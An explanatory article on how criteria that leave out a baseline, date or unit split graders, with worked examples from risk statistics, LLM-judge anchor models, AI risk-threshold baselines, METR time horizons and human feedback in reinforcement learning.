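# Unstated baselines, dates and units as a source of disagreement in grading rubrics

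## How a criterion with a missing value splits its graders

A grading rubric is a written set of criteria that a person or machine uses to grade a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, examiners to grade exam scripts, and AI developers to grade the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Each criterion is a condition or scale, such as "cites a source for every figure" or "clarity, from 1 to 5".

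Many criteria leave out a value they depend on. "Runs faster" needs an earlier speed to compare with, "names the prime minister" needs a date, and "gives a distance under 50" needs a unit. Graders who supply different values can give different grades to the same work, even when they agree about everything in it.

Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows their move into AI and sorts them by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall grade, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements. Yes-or-no statements don't protect against a missing value, even though they seem the safest choice because the grader doesn't have to judge degree. If anything, they make the problem worse, because whenever two graders disagree,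 their scores are as far apart as the scale allows.

### Rules and the graders who apply them

Two other kinds of rule do the same job as a rubric. A reward function turns an AI system's behaviour into the number that training increases. Instructions to evaluators set out how paid annotators, or a model standing in for them, should rate what they see. All of these take in work and return a grade, and a rubric can itself serve as the reward function. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward in that case as a weighted sum over the criteria:

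reward = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Suppose a criterion has a weight of 0.2, and its score flips from 1 to 0 because the grader interpreted a percentage differently. The reward drops by 0.2 even though the response is the same.

A grader applies the rule, and can be a person, an LLM judge or a program. An LLM judge is an LLM that receives a rubric and a piece of work and returns a grade. The most common program is the answer checker, which compares a final answer with a gold answer (the stored answer or label that a benchmark treats as correct) and returns right or wrong. One rubric can combine different kinds of grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks the criteria whose content it can extract and match against a known target, and an LLM judge handles those that require understanding language.

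Grading with a program doesn't prevent this disagreement, because the programmer has to choose the missing value in advance. If two programmers understand the question differently, one may store "25" as the gold answer and the other "1", and each checker will mark the other's answer wrong every time.

### The grade as a function of three things

The grade can be written as

grade = g(work, criterion, r)

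where r is the reference point: a value that the criterion needs before anyone can apply it. A reference point may be a baseline, a date or a unit. In a pairwise evaluation, where graders compare the answers of two models, the baseline is usually an anchor model, the fixed model against which all the others compete. A reading is one way of filling in a reference point that the criterion leaves open.

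Formal accounts of rubrics often have no place for r. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, defines each item of a rubric as a map from a prompt and a response to 0 or 1. In that notation, two graders who return different values for the same prompt and response cannot both be right, so somebody has made a mistake. With r as a further argument there is another explanation: both applied the criterion correctly, with different values of r. (If the criterion states its reference point, r can take only one value and the two notations come to the same thing.)

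Suppose a criterion is "reports a risk reduction above 20%", and an answer reports that a treatment lowers the risk of a disease from 4% to 3%. Two graders can both calculate the reduction correctly and still disagree. One measures it against the starting risk, gets (4 − 3) / 4 = 25%, and passes the answer. The other measures it against all patients, gets 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point, and fails the answer.

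Epidemiologists call the first quantity the relative risk reduction and the second the absolute risk reduction. *Understanding and communicating epidemiological measures of risk and benefit* warns that readers often misunderstand the two and wrongly compare them directly. The relative figure doesn't show how large the risk is. As *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* points out, falls from 10% to 5% and from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%.

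Graders who read the criterion differently still agree on some answers. A fall in risk from 50% to 10% passes on both readings, since it is a relative fall of 80% and an absolute fall of 40 points. A fall from 10% to 9% fails on both, since it is a relative fall of 10% and an absolute fall of 1 point. Because the starting risk cannot exceed 100%, any fall of more than 20 points is also a fall of more than 20% of the starting risk. So whenever the readings conflict, the answer passes on the relative reading and fails on the absolute one.

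A risk of 4% cannot fall by more than 4 percentage points, so no treatment for this disease could meet the criterion on the absolute reading. A grader who notices this will probably choose the relative reading, but one who takes "above 20%" as a demand for a large benefit to patients may be content to fail the answer.

Even trained people can mix up these quantities. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave nearly the same numbers to 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro. In their scenario, 4% of patients would suffer multiple tooth loss without treatment and 3% with it. They told 49 of the dentists about the 4% and described the benefit as a 25% relative reduction, then asked how many patients in 100 would avoid tooth loss because of the treatment. Twelve gave the correct answer, which is 1, and the most common answer was 25. Plain counts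 helped only a little, with 17 of the 52 dentists who saw them answering correctly.

The trial applies to grading only indirectly. The dentists' question had one right answer, so a dentist who wrote 25 was wrong, but a grader given only "above 20%" has no right answer to find. Still, it would be rash to assume that a panel of graders will all independently choose the same quantity.

The split over the 4%-to-3% answer is an example of spurious disagreement, which is a difference between grades that disappears once the graders use the same reading. If both use the relative reading, both pass the answer; if both use the absolute reading, both fail it. "Spurious" refers to the apparent dispute about the work. The grades themselves may have real consequences for whoever receives them. (Labels can also differ harmlessly for other reasons. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning, annotators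 who reviewed their differing labels often accepted both as correct at once.)

A similar split occurs in real examinations. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners grade the same Thai bar-exam answers using the same question, official grading regulation and gold answer. One candidate reached the right conclusions but did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which the gold answer marks as decisive. The examiners agreed on both points, but their scores out of 10 were 1, 7 and 8. The regulation has no rule on how many marks to deduct for such an omission, so one examiner treated it as fatal to the reasoning and the other two treated it as a minor defect. The missing piece is a rule rather than a baseline, date or unit, but it affects the grade in the same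 way as r. Adding such a rule would presumably bring the scores together, though the study did not test this.

### What an agreement score can conceal

Suppose 60% of graders take the relative reading of the risk criterion and 40% take the absolute one. Two graders picked at random disagree if the first takes the relative reading and the second the absolute (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), or the reverse (another 0.24), so they disagree 48% of the time. An even split would give 50%, the maximum for two readings, so a 60% majority barely reduces disagreement. With a 90–10 split, two graders would still disagree 18% of the time.

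In a hypothetical set of 100 pass/fail items, 30 have this gap. Each grader picks a reading afresh on each of the 30, again with a 60% chance of the relative one. The graders always agree on the other 70, half of which pass. Two graders will then agree, on average, on 70 + 30 × 0.52 = 85.6 of the 100 items.

Raw agreement flatters graders, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement between two graders that corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the definition:

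κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each assigned passes and fails at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

In the example, each grader passes 35 of the clear items and on average 30 × 0.6 = 18 of the others, which makes 53 out of 100. So Pₑ = 0.53² + 0.47² = 0.5018, and κ = (0.856 − 0.5018) / (1 − 0.5018), or about 0.71.

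Many researchers would be satisfied with a kappa of 0.71. The best-known verbal scale, by Landis and Koch, labels it "substantial", although McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* recommends for clinical laboratories, labels it only "moderate". But the 0.71 combines two groups of items with very different levels of agreement. On the 70 clear items, kappa is 1. On the other 30, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 52%, so kappa is exactly 0.

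Krippendorff's alpha also corrects agreement for chance, and it works for any number of graders. It allows missing grades, and on a numerical scale it can weight disagreements by their size. The formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. When two graders sort items into plain categories and no grades are missing, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because kappa estimates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, while alpha pools all the grades. James describes the two as equivalent in this case.

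The difference shows up if each grader uses one reading throughout. Then the 52% of pairs that share a reading agree on all 100 items, and the rest disagree on all 30 gap items. Average agreement is still 85.6%, but no pair has that figure. In a pair with opposite readings, one grader passes 65 items and the other 35, which gives a kappa of 0.45 and an alpha of 0.40.

Carelessness, however, can produce almost the same results as the original case. This could happen with 100 items that have no missing values, half of which deserve a pass, if each grader makes a random error on 7.8% of them.

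| Source of the disagreement | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 gap items, a fresh reading on each | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30 gap items, two graders with fixed and opposite readings | 70% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| No gap items, random slips on 7.8% of all items | 85.6% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first and last rows match, but they call for different remedies. If slips are the problem, adding graders helps. When a panel of three that decides by majority vote replaces each grader, two panels will disagree on only about 3.4% of items, because two graders rarely slip on the same item. On a gap item, adding graders barely helps. A panel arrives at the relative reading with probability 0.648, so two panels still disagree 46% of the time, compared with 48% for single graders.

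In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) took data with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators' errors, and trained a neural network on the result. If the errors were random, the network largely ignored them and scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted test data. If the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test scores could come out too high because the test data contained the same overuse. When the relationship to be learned was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, the usual mark of reliable data in their field. They advised looking for patterns in the disagreement as well as its amount. A grader who consistently applies one reading of a criterion produces such a pattern, and splitting the variance of grades by reading is one way to look for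 it.

The Thai examiners show the opposite danger, that a low score can look like general unreliability. Their alpha was 0.36 over 15 answers, and 0.73 without the three answers that raised the problem of the missing citation. The sample is small, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues expect the exact values to change if the study is repeated, but it is clear enough that most of the disagreement came from those three answers.

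### Missing values, vague boundaries, values and slips

Graders can disagree because a criterion lacks a reference point, because it is ambiguous, because it is vague, or because they make errors, and these four sources are easy to confuse. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) separates the last three. It calls a task indeterminate if some of its items have more than one correct response, and traces this to instructions that are ambiguous (they contain too little information to identify a single interpretation) or vague (they leave it unclear where to draw the line).

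Their example of ambiguity is whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

A missing reference point makes a criterion ambiguous. The risk criterion would instead be vague if it read "reports a substantial reduction relative to the starting risk". Every grader would then arrive at 25%, but they may still disagree about whether 25% is substantial. Vagueness mostly causes disagreement about borderline cases, since hardly anyone would argue about 2% or 90%. A missing reference point can split graders even when neither reading is borderline, as when one gives 25, well above the threshold of 20, and the other gives 1, well below it. A criterion can also be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity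 Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. Even after an LLM judge has settled on one meaning, it still has to decide borderline cases.

Graders can also disagree because their values differ. Two graders may apply "reports a benefit that justifies the side effects" with the same facts and definitions, but weigh the side effects differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a lack of information in the instructions, from subjectivity, which is a dependence on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs. Adding a baseline or date will not settle a dispute about values. The rubric writer can specify whose values count, but the graders will still disagree privately.

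The remaining source of disagreement is inattention, as when a grader overlooks the "3%" and marks the criterion unmet. The grader can correct this by rereading, without any change to the rubric.

How much disagreement each source accounts for depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, reports that Sandri and colleagues used a similar division in 2023 (sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity) and found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in labelling offensive language. Numerical criteria may differ, although the evidence is thin. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement in 11 of 30 judgments (37%) on numerical criteria, compared with 21.5% of judgments overall.

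Information can also be missing from the work being graded instead of the criterion. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a comment containing a reclaimed slur. A rater needs to know who wrote the comment before deciding whether it is hate speech. In the risk example, if an answer reported "a 25% reduction" but omitted the starting risk, graders could not apply a criterion about absolute reductions, however well it was worded.

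Evaluators usually score an LLM judge by the probability that its response equals the gold label. The 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues replaces the single label with a valid response set, which contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, and counts the judge as correct if its response is in the set. For the 4%-to-3% answer, the set is {pass, fail}. A judge might take the absolute reading on all 30 gap items while the gold labels follow the human majority's relative reading. If it grades the other 70 items correctly, it scores 70% against the gold labels and 100% against the valid response sets. In a synthetic experiment, Guerdan and colleagues found that gold labels underestimate performance in this way, and by more as the share of indeterminate items grows.

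Working out the set for every item takes a lot of work, so they propose bounds. Leaving rater error aside, if a judge matches 60% of the gold labels and an estimated 30% of items are indeterminate, its true performance lies between 60% and 90%, because at most 30 points of its apparent errors were valid responses. If the evaluator also knows which items are indeterminate, and only 12 of the judge's 40 mismatches in 100 items fall on them, the upper bound drops to 72%.

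Accepting either response makes sense for "derogatory". Guerdan and colleagues argue that evaluators of safety and harm cannot simply discard ambiguous questions, because many people regard those tasks as inherently subjective. Accepting both makes less sense for the risk criterion, because whoever wrote "above 20%" most likely had one quantity in mind. Adding the word "relative" would leave only one valid verdict. Without it, a rule that accepts both verdicts may credit a judge for an interpretation the criterion's writer never intended. The framework also covers only tasks with a fixed list of options, so it does not apply to the Thai essay scores.

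In a follow-up, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that most grading forms make raters choose one option even when they consider several reasonable, which complicates inferring readings from grades. They model the observed grades on an item as O = F(Eθ*). Here θ* gives the shares of raters who, on careful reflection, would endorse only "pass", only "fail" or both. E describes raters' errors, and F describes how raters who endorse both choose between them when they have to.

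Suppose no grader makes a mistake, and 60% of graders pass the 4%-to-3% answer while 40% fail it. This split could arise in two ways. Perhaps 60% of the graders thought only of the relative reading and 40% only of the absolute one, so none of them knows that the criterion has a gap. Or perhaps every grader saw both readings and had a 60% chance of choosing "pass", in which case they all know about the gap, but the form has no box for reporting it.

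## Baselines in comparisons and risk assessments

Words such as "better", "improved" and "adds risk" depend on a baseline. Suppose a student scores 52, 68 and 61 on three tests, and a grader has to decide whether the last result "shows improvement". It is 9 points higher than the first score but 7 points lower than the second, so the answer depends on which one the grader uses as the baseline. Similarly, a new AI model may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but hardly any compared with the models that people can already use.

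### Ranking models against an anchor

The clearest measurements of how much a baseline matters come from rankings of LLMs. On open-ended tasks there is no gold answer, so evaluators often show an LLM judge two models' answers to the same query and ask which is better. With 22 models there are 231 possible pairs, and on a benchmark of 750 queries a full round-robin takes 231 × 750 = 173,250 comparisons. An anchor model makes this cheaper:

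1. The evaluator picks one model as the anchor and collects its answer to every query.
2. For each of the other models, the judge compares its answers with the anchor's and returns a clear win, a slight win, a tie, a slight loss or a clear loss.
3. A win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, and the average is the model's win rate. A model with 300 wins, 60 ties and 390 losses has a win rate of (300 + 30) / 750 = 44%.
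4. The evaluator sorts the models by win rate.

This takes 21 × 750 = 15,750 comparisons, an eleventh of the full number. Two popular benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, work this way.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor changes the ranking. They used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 500 difficult real-world queries and 250 creative-writing ones. They then compared each ranking with one from a full round-robin, run with five different judges (866,250 comparisons in all), and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

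The correlations here are values of Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently is (1 − τ) / 2. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, correlation with the round-robin ranking ranged from 0.957, when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, to 0.818, when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models. The ranking made with Gemma therefore ordered 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the round-robin, and the one made with o3 ordered 21 differently. Correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.581 (Qwen3 32B) to 0.324 (o3 again), so those rankings differed from the human one on 21% and 34% of pairs.

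| Judge | Correlation with round-robin, best and worst anchor | Correlation with human ranking, best and worst anchor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957, 0.818 | 0.581, 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948, 0.662 | 0.590, 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957, 0.766 | 0.495, 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965, 0.801 | 0.505, 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965, 0.818 | 0.419, 0.257 |

o3 was the worst anchor for every judge on both measures, but no single model was the best for all of them. The gap between the best and worst anchors in the last column is between 0.16 and 0.30. For comparison, the judges' own round-robin rankings correlated with the human ranking at between 0.333 and 0.514, a gap of 0.18. Choosing the anchor therefore matters about as much as choosing the judge, although evaluators usually take far more care over the judge. (A summary table in the study gives somewhat different figures, such as 0.562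 and 0.371 for DeepSeek-V3 and the human ranking, so the exact gaps are uncertain.)

A very strong anchor is poor at distinguishing between models because it beats nearly all of them. o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 queries, so with o3 as the anchor they all score 0 on those queries, which then have no effect on the order of the win rates. A very weak anchor has the opposite problem, since nearly every model scores 1. If a share p of the models beat the anchor on a query, two models picked at random get different results with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half the models beat the anchor, but under 10% when only one in twenty does.

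Counting slight and clear losses as different results recovers some information. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, two models then get different verdicts on 45% of queries when the anchor is o3, 51% when it is the weak Llama 4 Maverick, and 61% when it is o3 Mini, the most informative anchor in the study.

These percentages determine how many queries a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the queries that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 such queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard sign test. With o3 Mini as the anchor that takes about 1,010 queries in total, and with o3 about 1,370. Arena-Hard has only 750, so it cannot reliably separate models this close with any of the 22 anchors. (For a 60–40 advantage, 341 queries are enough even with o3.)

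The pattern is less regular for weak anchors. With both GPT-OSS judges, Llama 4 Maverick was a better anchor than average, though these judges may not have ranked it near the bottom. A repeat on AlpacaEval with 11 models fits the theory better. The worst anchor there was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, with a correlation of 0.600, and the second worst was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, with 0.782. AlpacaEval's default anchor is also a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the same one.

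Both readings of the risk criterion were legitimate, but some anchors produce more accurate rankings than others. Two evaluators who both use o3 as the anchor will agree more than two who use different anchors, but both their rankings will be poor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked anchor for a full ranking, after a check on a small sample. They make an exception for questions with a natural baseline. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method beats an older one should compare the two directly, even if either would be an uninformative anchor for other models.

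### Circular preferences

Even a well-chosen anchor affects the ranking if the judge's preferences are circular, meaning that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such preferences with 20 models on AlpacaEval. They first compared the models three at a time on single instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the rate was highest for three models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Most of these cases involved near-ties, and the rate fell below 3% for both judges when the researchers stopped treating near-ties as ties.

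Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, partly explains the inconsistencies. But some remained on instructions where swapping the order of the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's preference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close in quality.

For whole models, averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles as long as the judge saw each pair in both orders. With a random order and a single call to the judge, one appeared. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. An evaluator who had only these three models would get a different ranking from each anchor:

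| Anchor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B | Claude 3 Opus |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yi-34B | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-72B |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B |

The anchor always ranks in the middle because one of the other two models beats it and the other loses to it. Across the three choices of anchor, each model ranks first once and last once. More queries wouldn't help if the cycle is real.

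Full cycles between models seem to be rare, but milder inconsistencies can also change a ranking. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, so they tie when either is the anchor. But GPT-4-Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the anchor, winning 72% of the time to GPT-4o's 68%. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor, only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% kept their rank between any two lists. Exact rank is a strict measure, though, because one model that moves up several places shifts every model it passes.

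A round-robin avoids the choice of anchor, but it may not bring the ranking much closer to human opinion. In Xu and colleagues' study, a round-robin raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3% after a correction for answer length, which amounts to four more of the 190 pairs in the right order. In the anchor-selection study, DeepSeek-V3's round-robin ranking had a correlation of only 0.495 with the human ranking, and six of the 22 anchors gave higher correlations.

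### Win rates without their anchor

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both specify their baseline model, so an evaluator who runs them doesn't have to guess it. But when somebody quotes a win rate without naming the baseline, readers have to guess what the model was compared against.

The AlpacaEval figures that Xu and colleagues list show how large the effect can be. Against GPT-4-Turbo, Qwen1.5-72B had a win rate of 26.5% and Mistral-7B had one of 14.7%. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores, gives each model a strength s and sets

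P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

The odds that A beats B are then the odds that A beats a third model divided by the odds that B beats that same model. Qwen's odds against GPT-4-Turbo are 0.265 / 0.735 = 0.36, and Mistral's are 0.147 / 0.853 = 0.17. Their ratio is about 2.1, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68% for Qwen against Mistral. Qwen therefore fails a criterion such as "wins more than half of its comparisons" when the anchor is GPT-4-Turbo but passes when it is Mistral.

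An anchor that ranks in the middle of this year's models will also fall near the bottom once better ones arrive, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise evaluators to keep adjusting their choice to the models they are ranking. But after the anchor changes, 60% on the new version of a benchmark doesn't mean the same as 60% on the old one, and a reader who sees only the percentages can't tell that the anchor changed.

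### Added risk compared with what

AI developers face the same question when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at that level.

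Suppose evaluators test novices on a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Of these novices, 10% succeed with the tools of 2021, 40% with everything publicly available today (including AI models already on the market), and 45% with the new model. The new model raises the success rate by 35 percentage points over the 2021 baseline but by only 5 over today's. If an increase of 20 points counts as "meaningful", the new model meets that threshold only against the 2021 baseline. Two evaluators who agree on all three success rates could still disagree about whether the model needs safeguards because they chose baselines from different years.

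The main argument for a fixed date is that a moving baseline can hide a large change made up of small steps. If each new model raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points over what they could achieve with the tools already available, none will reach the 20-point threshold, even after eight models have raised the rate from 10% to 50%. Against a fixed 2021 baseline, the fourth model reaches the threshold.

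However, a fixed date becomes a poor guide to what a single release would change. If a new model is no more helpful than one anybody can already download, withholding it protects almost nobody, yet it still counts as High when compared with the tools of 2021. Both baselines are reasonable, since the 2021 one measures how far AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, while today's measures how much this release would add.

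OpenAI uses both, at different stages. The capability threshold uses a fixed baseline year, but when the company's safety advisers judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk from other developers' models. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It may do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company announces the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

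Even with the year named, "meaningful" is still vague, and the 2021 baseline is hard to reproduce. A control group that searches the internet in 2026 will find pages written since 2021, some of them by AI, so its success rate probably overstates what novices could do with the older tools. Evaluators who use such a group without adjusting for this are measuring against today's tools, even though the threshold specifies those of 2021.

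OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union, still uses the 2021 baseline for the second of its three tiers of biological and chemical risk. The first tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines" and gives no year. The model in the example fits both descriptions, because it adds little to what is public today but a lot to what was available in 2021. Presumably OpenAI would apply the higher tier.

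The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Not all the other thresholds in the 2025 version specify a baseline year. For cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and evaluators could take "existing" to mean when OpenAI wrote the document or when they test the model. For AI that speeds up AI research, one definition of Critical is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. If AI assistance had since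 cut the normal time to 10 weeks, four weeks would be only two and a half times as fast as normal. An evaluator who used the newer baseline would not call the model Critical until a generation took two weeks.

### Whose time counts as human time

People also serve as a baseline for AI, and the result depends on which people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define this as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. They fit the formula

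P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

For human completion times, METR mostly used skilled professionals who knew the field but had no prior experience of the particular task. It also timed people on a small set of real issues from its own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code well. The AI models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

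Dividing every human time in the formula by the same number divides the fitted time horizon by that number too, and the formula fits the data equally well. Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes. If the ratio from METR's own code held for all the tasks, o3's time horizon would be 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. A grader with the criterion "can complete tasks that take a human an hour" would pass o3 on the contractors' times and fail it on the maintainers'. Time horizons in the study doubled about every 207 days, so this difference equals 16 to 28 months of AI progress. The ratio comes from only a few tasks in one organisation's code and may be quite different elsewhere.

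The right group to compare against depends on who would do the work without AI. A company that wants to know whether AI could replace a newly hired contractor needs the contractors' times, but a company whose maintainers would otherwise do the work needs the maintainers' times.

If contractors always took the same multiple of maintainers' time, switching between the two baselines would shift all the time horizons without changing how fast they grow. The growth rate changes too if the multiple depends on task length. Suppose a maintainer needs 5 minutes for an easy issue and 4 hours for a hard one, while a contractor needs 50 minutes and 8 hours. A model whose time horizon rises from the easy issue to the hard one has improved 48-fold in maintainer time, or 5.6 doublings, but only 9.6-fold in contractor time, or 3.3 doublings.

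The choice of human baseline may have affected results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Its human completion times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. With those estimates, AI models' time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates may understate how long contractors would take, especially on the easier issues.

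METR's human times include only successful attempts. On the longer tasks, 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded.

These details are easy to lose in a summary. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, introduces human time as the time a professional software engineer takes to complete a task successfully. A maintainer is also a professional software engineer, so a reader with only that definition could not tell which of the two times to use.

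Human work can also be the baseline for quality. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written fixes that an automated grader had scored. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written reference fixes, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's. If the grader passed 60% of a model's fixes, the adjusted rate would typically be 36%, which means that maintainers accepted 0.36 × 0.68, or about 24%, of the fixes. The criterion "maintainers accept at least a third of its fixes" is met if the baseline is human work, but not if it is all the fixes that the model submitted.

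## Baselines in reward functions and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) learns to increase a reward, which can come from a formula or from a person who watches the agent. Either kind of reward depends on a baseline, much as a grade does.

Suppose an action is worth 6 points, the agent usually gets 4 in that situation, and the best available action is worth 10. A trainer who scores the action on its own gives 6. One who compares it with the agent's usual behaviour gives +2, and one who compares it with the best available action gives −4. The learning algorithm receives only the number, so its designer has to assume which baseline, if any, the trainer used.

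### The same step, praised and punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether trainers score an action in itself. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with punishments such as scolding on the negative side and praise and treats on the positive side.

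The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it walked straight through the green squares (bad), took a detour around them (alright) or took the shortest permitted route (good), depending on the participant's group. In the third round it took the detour for every group, and the researchers compared the groups' scores for the first step of that detour.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation |
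|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad group differed significantly from each of the others, but the gap between −18.3 and −10.8 could be due to chance. The standard deviations are large, so trainers who saw the same dog also disagreed a lot. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, because the researchers told participants at the start how good their dog was.

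MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an action's advantage as its gain over the average action in that situation.

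Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. For a dog that has always crossed the green squares, V is 2 and the detour has an advantage of +4. For a dog that has always taken the shortest route, V is 10 and the advantage is −4. Both signs match the experiment. But for a dog that has always taken the detour, the advantage is 0, and the trainers gave −18.3. They may have compared the detour with the shortest route, which was the best possible. That baseline wouldn't explain the positive feedback for the dog that had always crossed the green squares, since the shortest route was available to that dog too. The trainers probably didn't all use the same baseline.

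The advantage also shrinks as the agent learns. If the bad dog now takes the detour with probability p, V rises to 2 + 4p and the detour's advantage falls to 4(1 − p). That advantage is 2 when the dog takes the detour half the time and 0 when it always does. A trainer whose praise tracks the advantage will therefore praise the detour less and less, even though it is as good a step as before.

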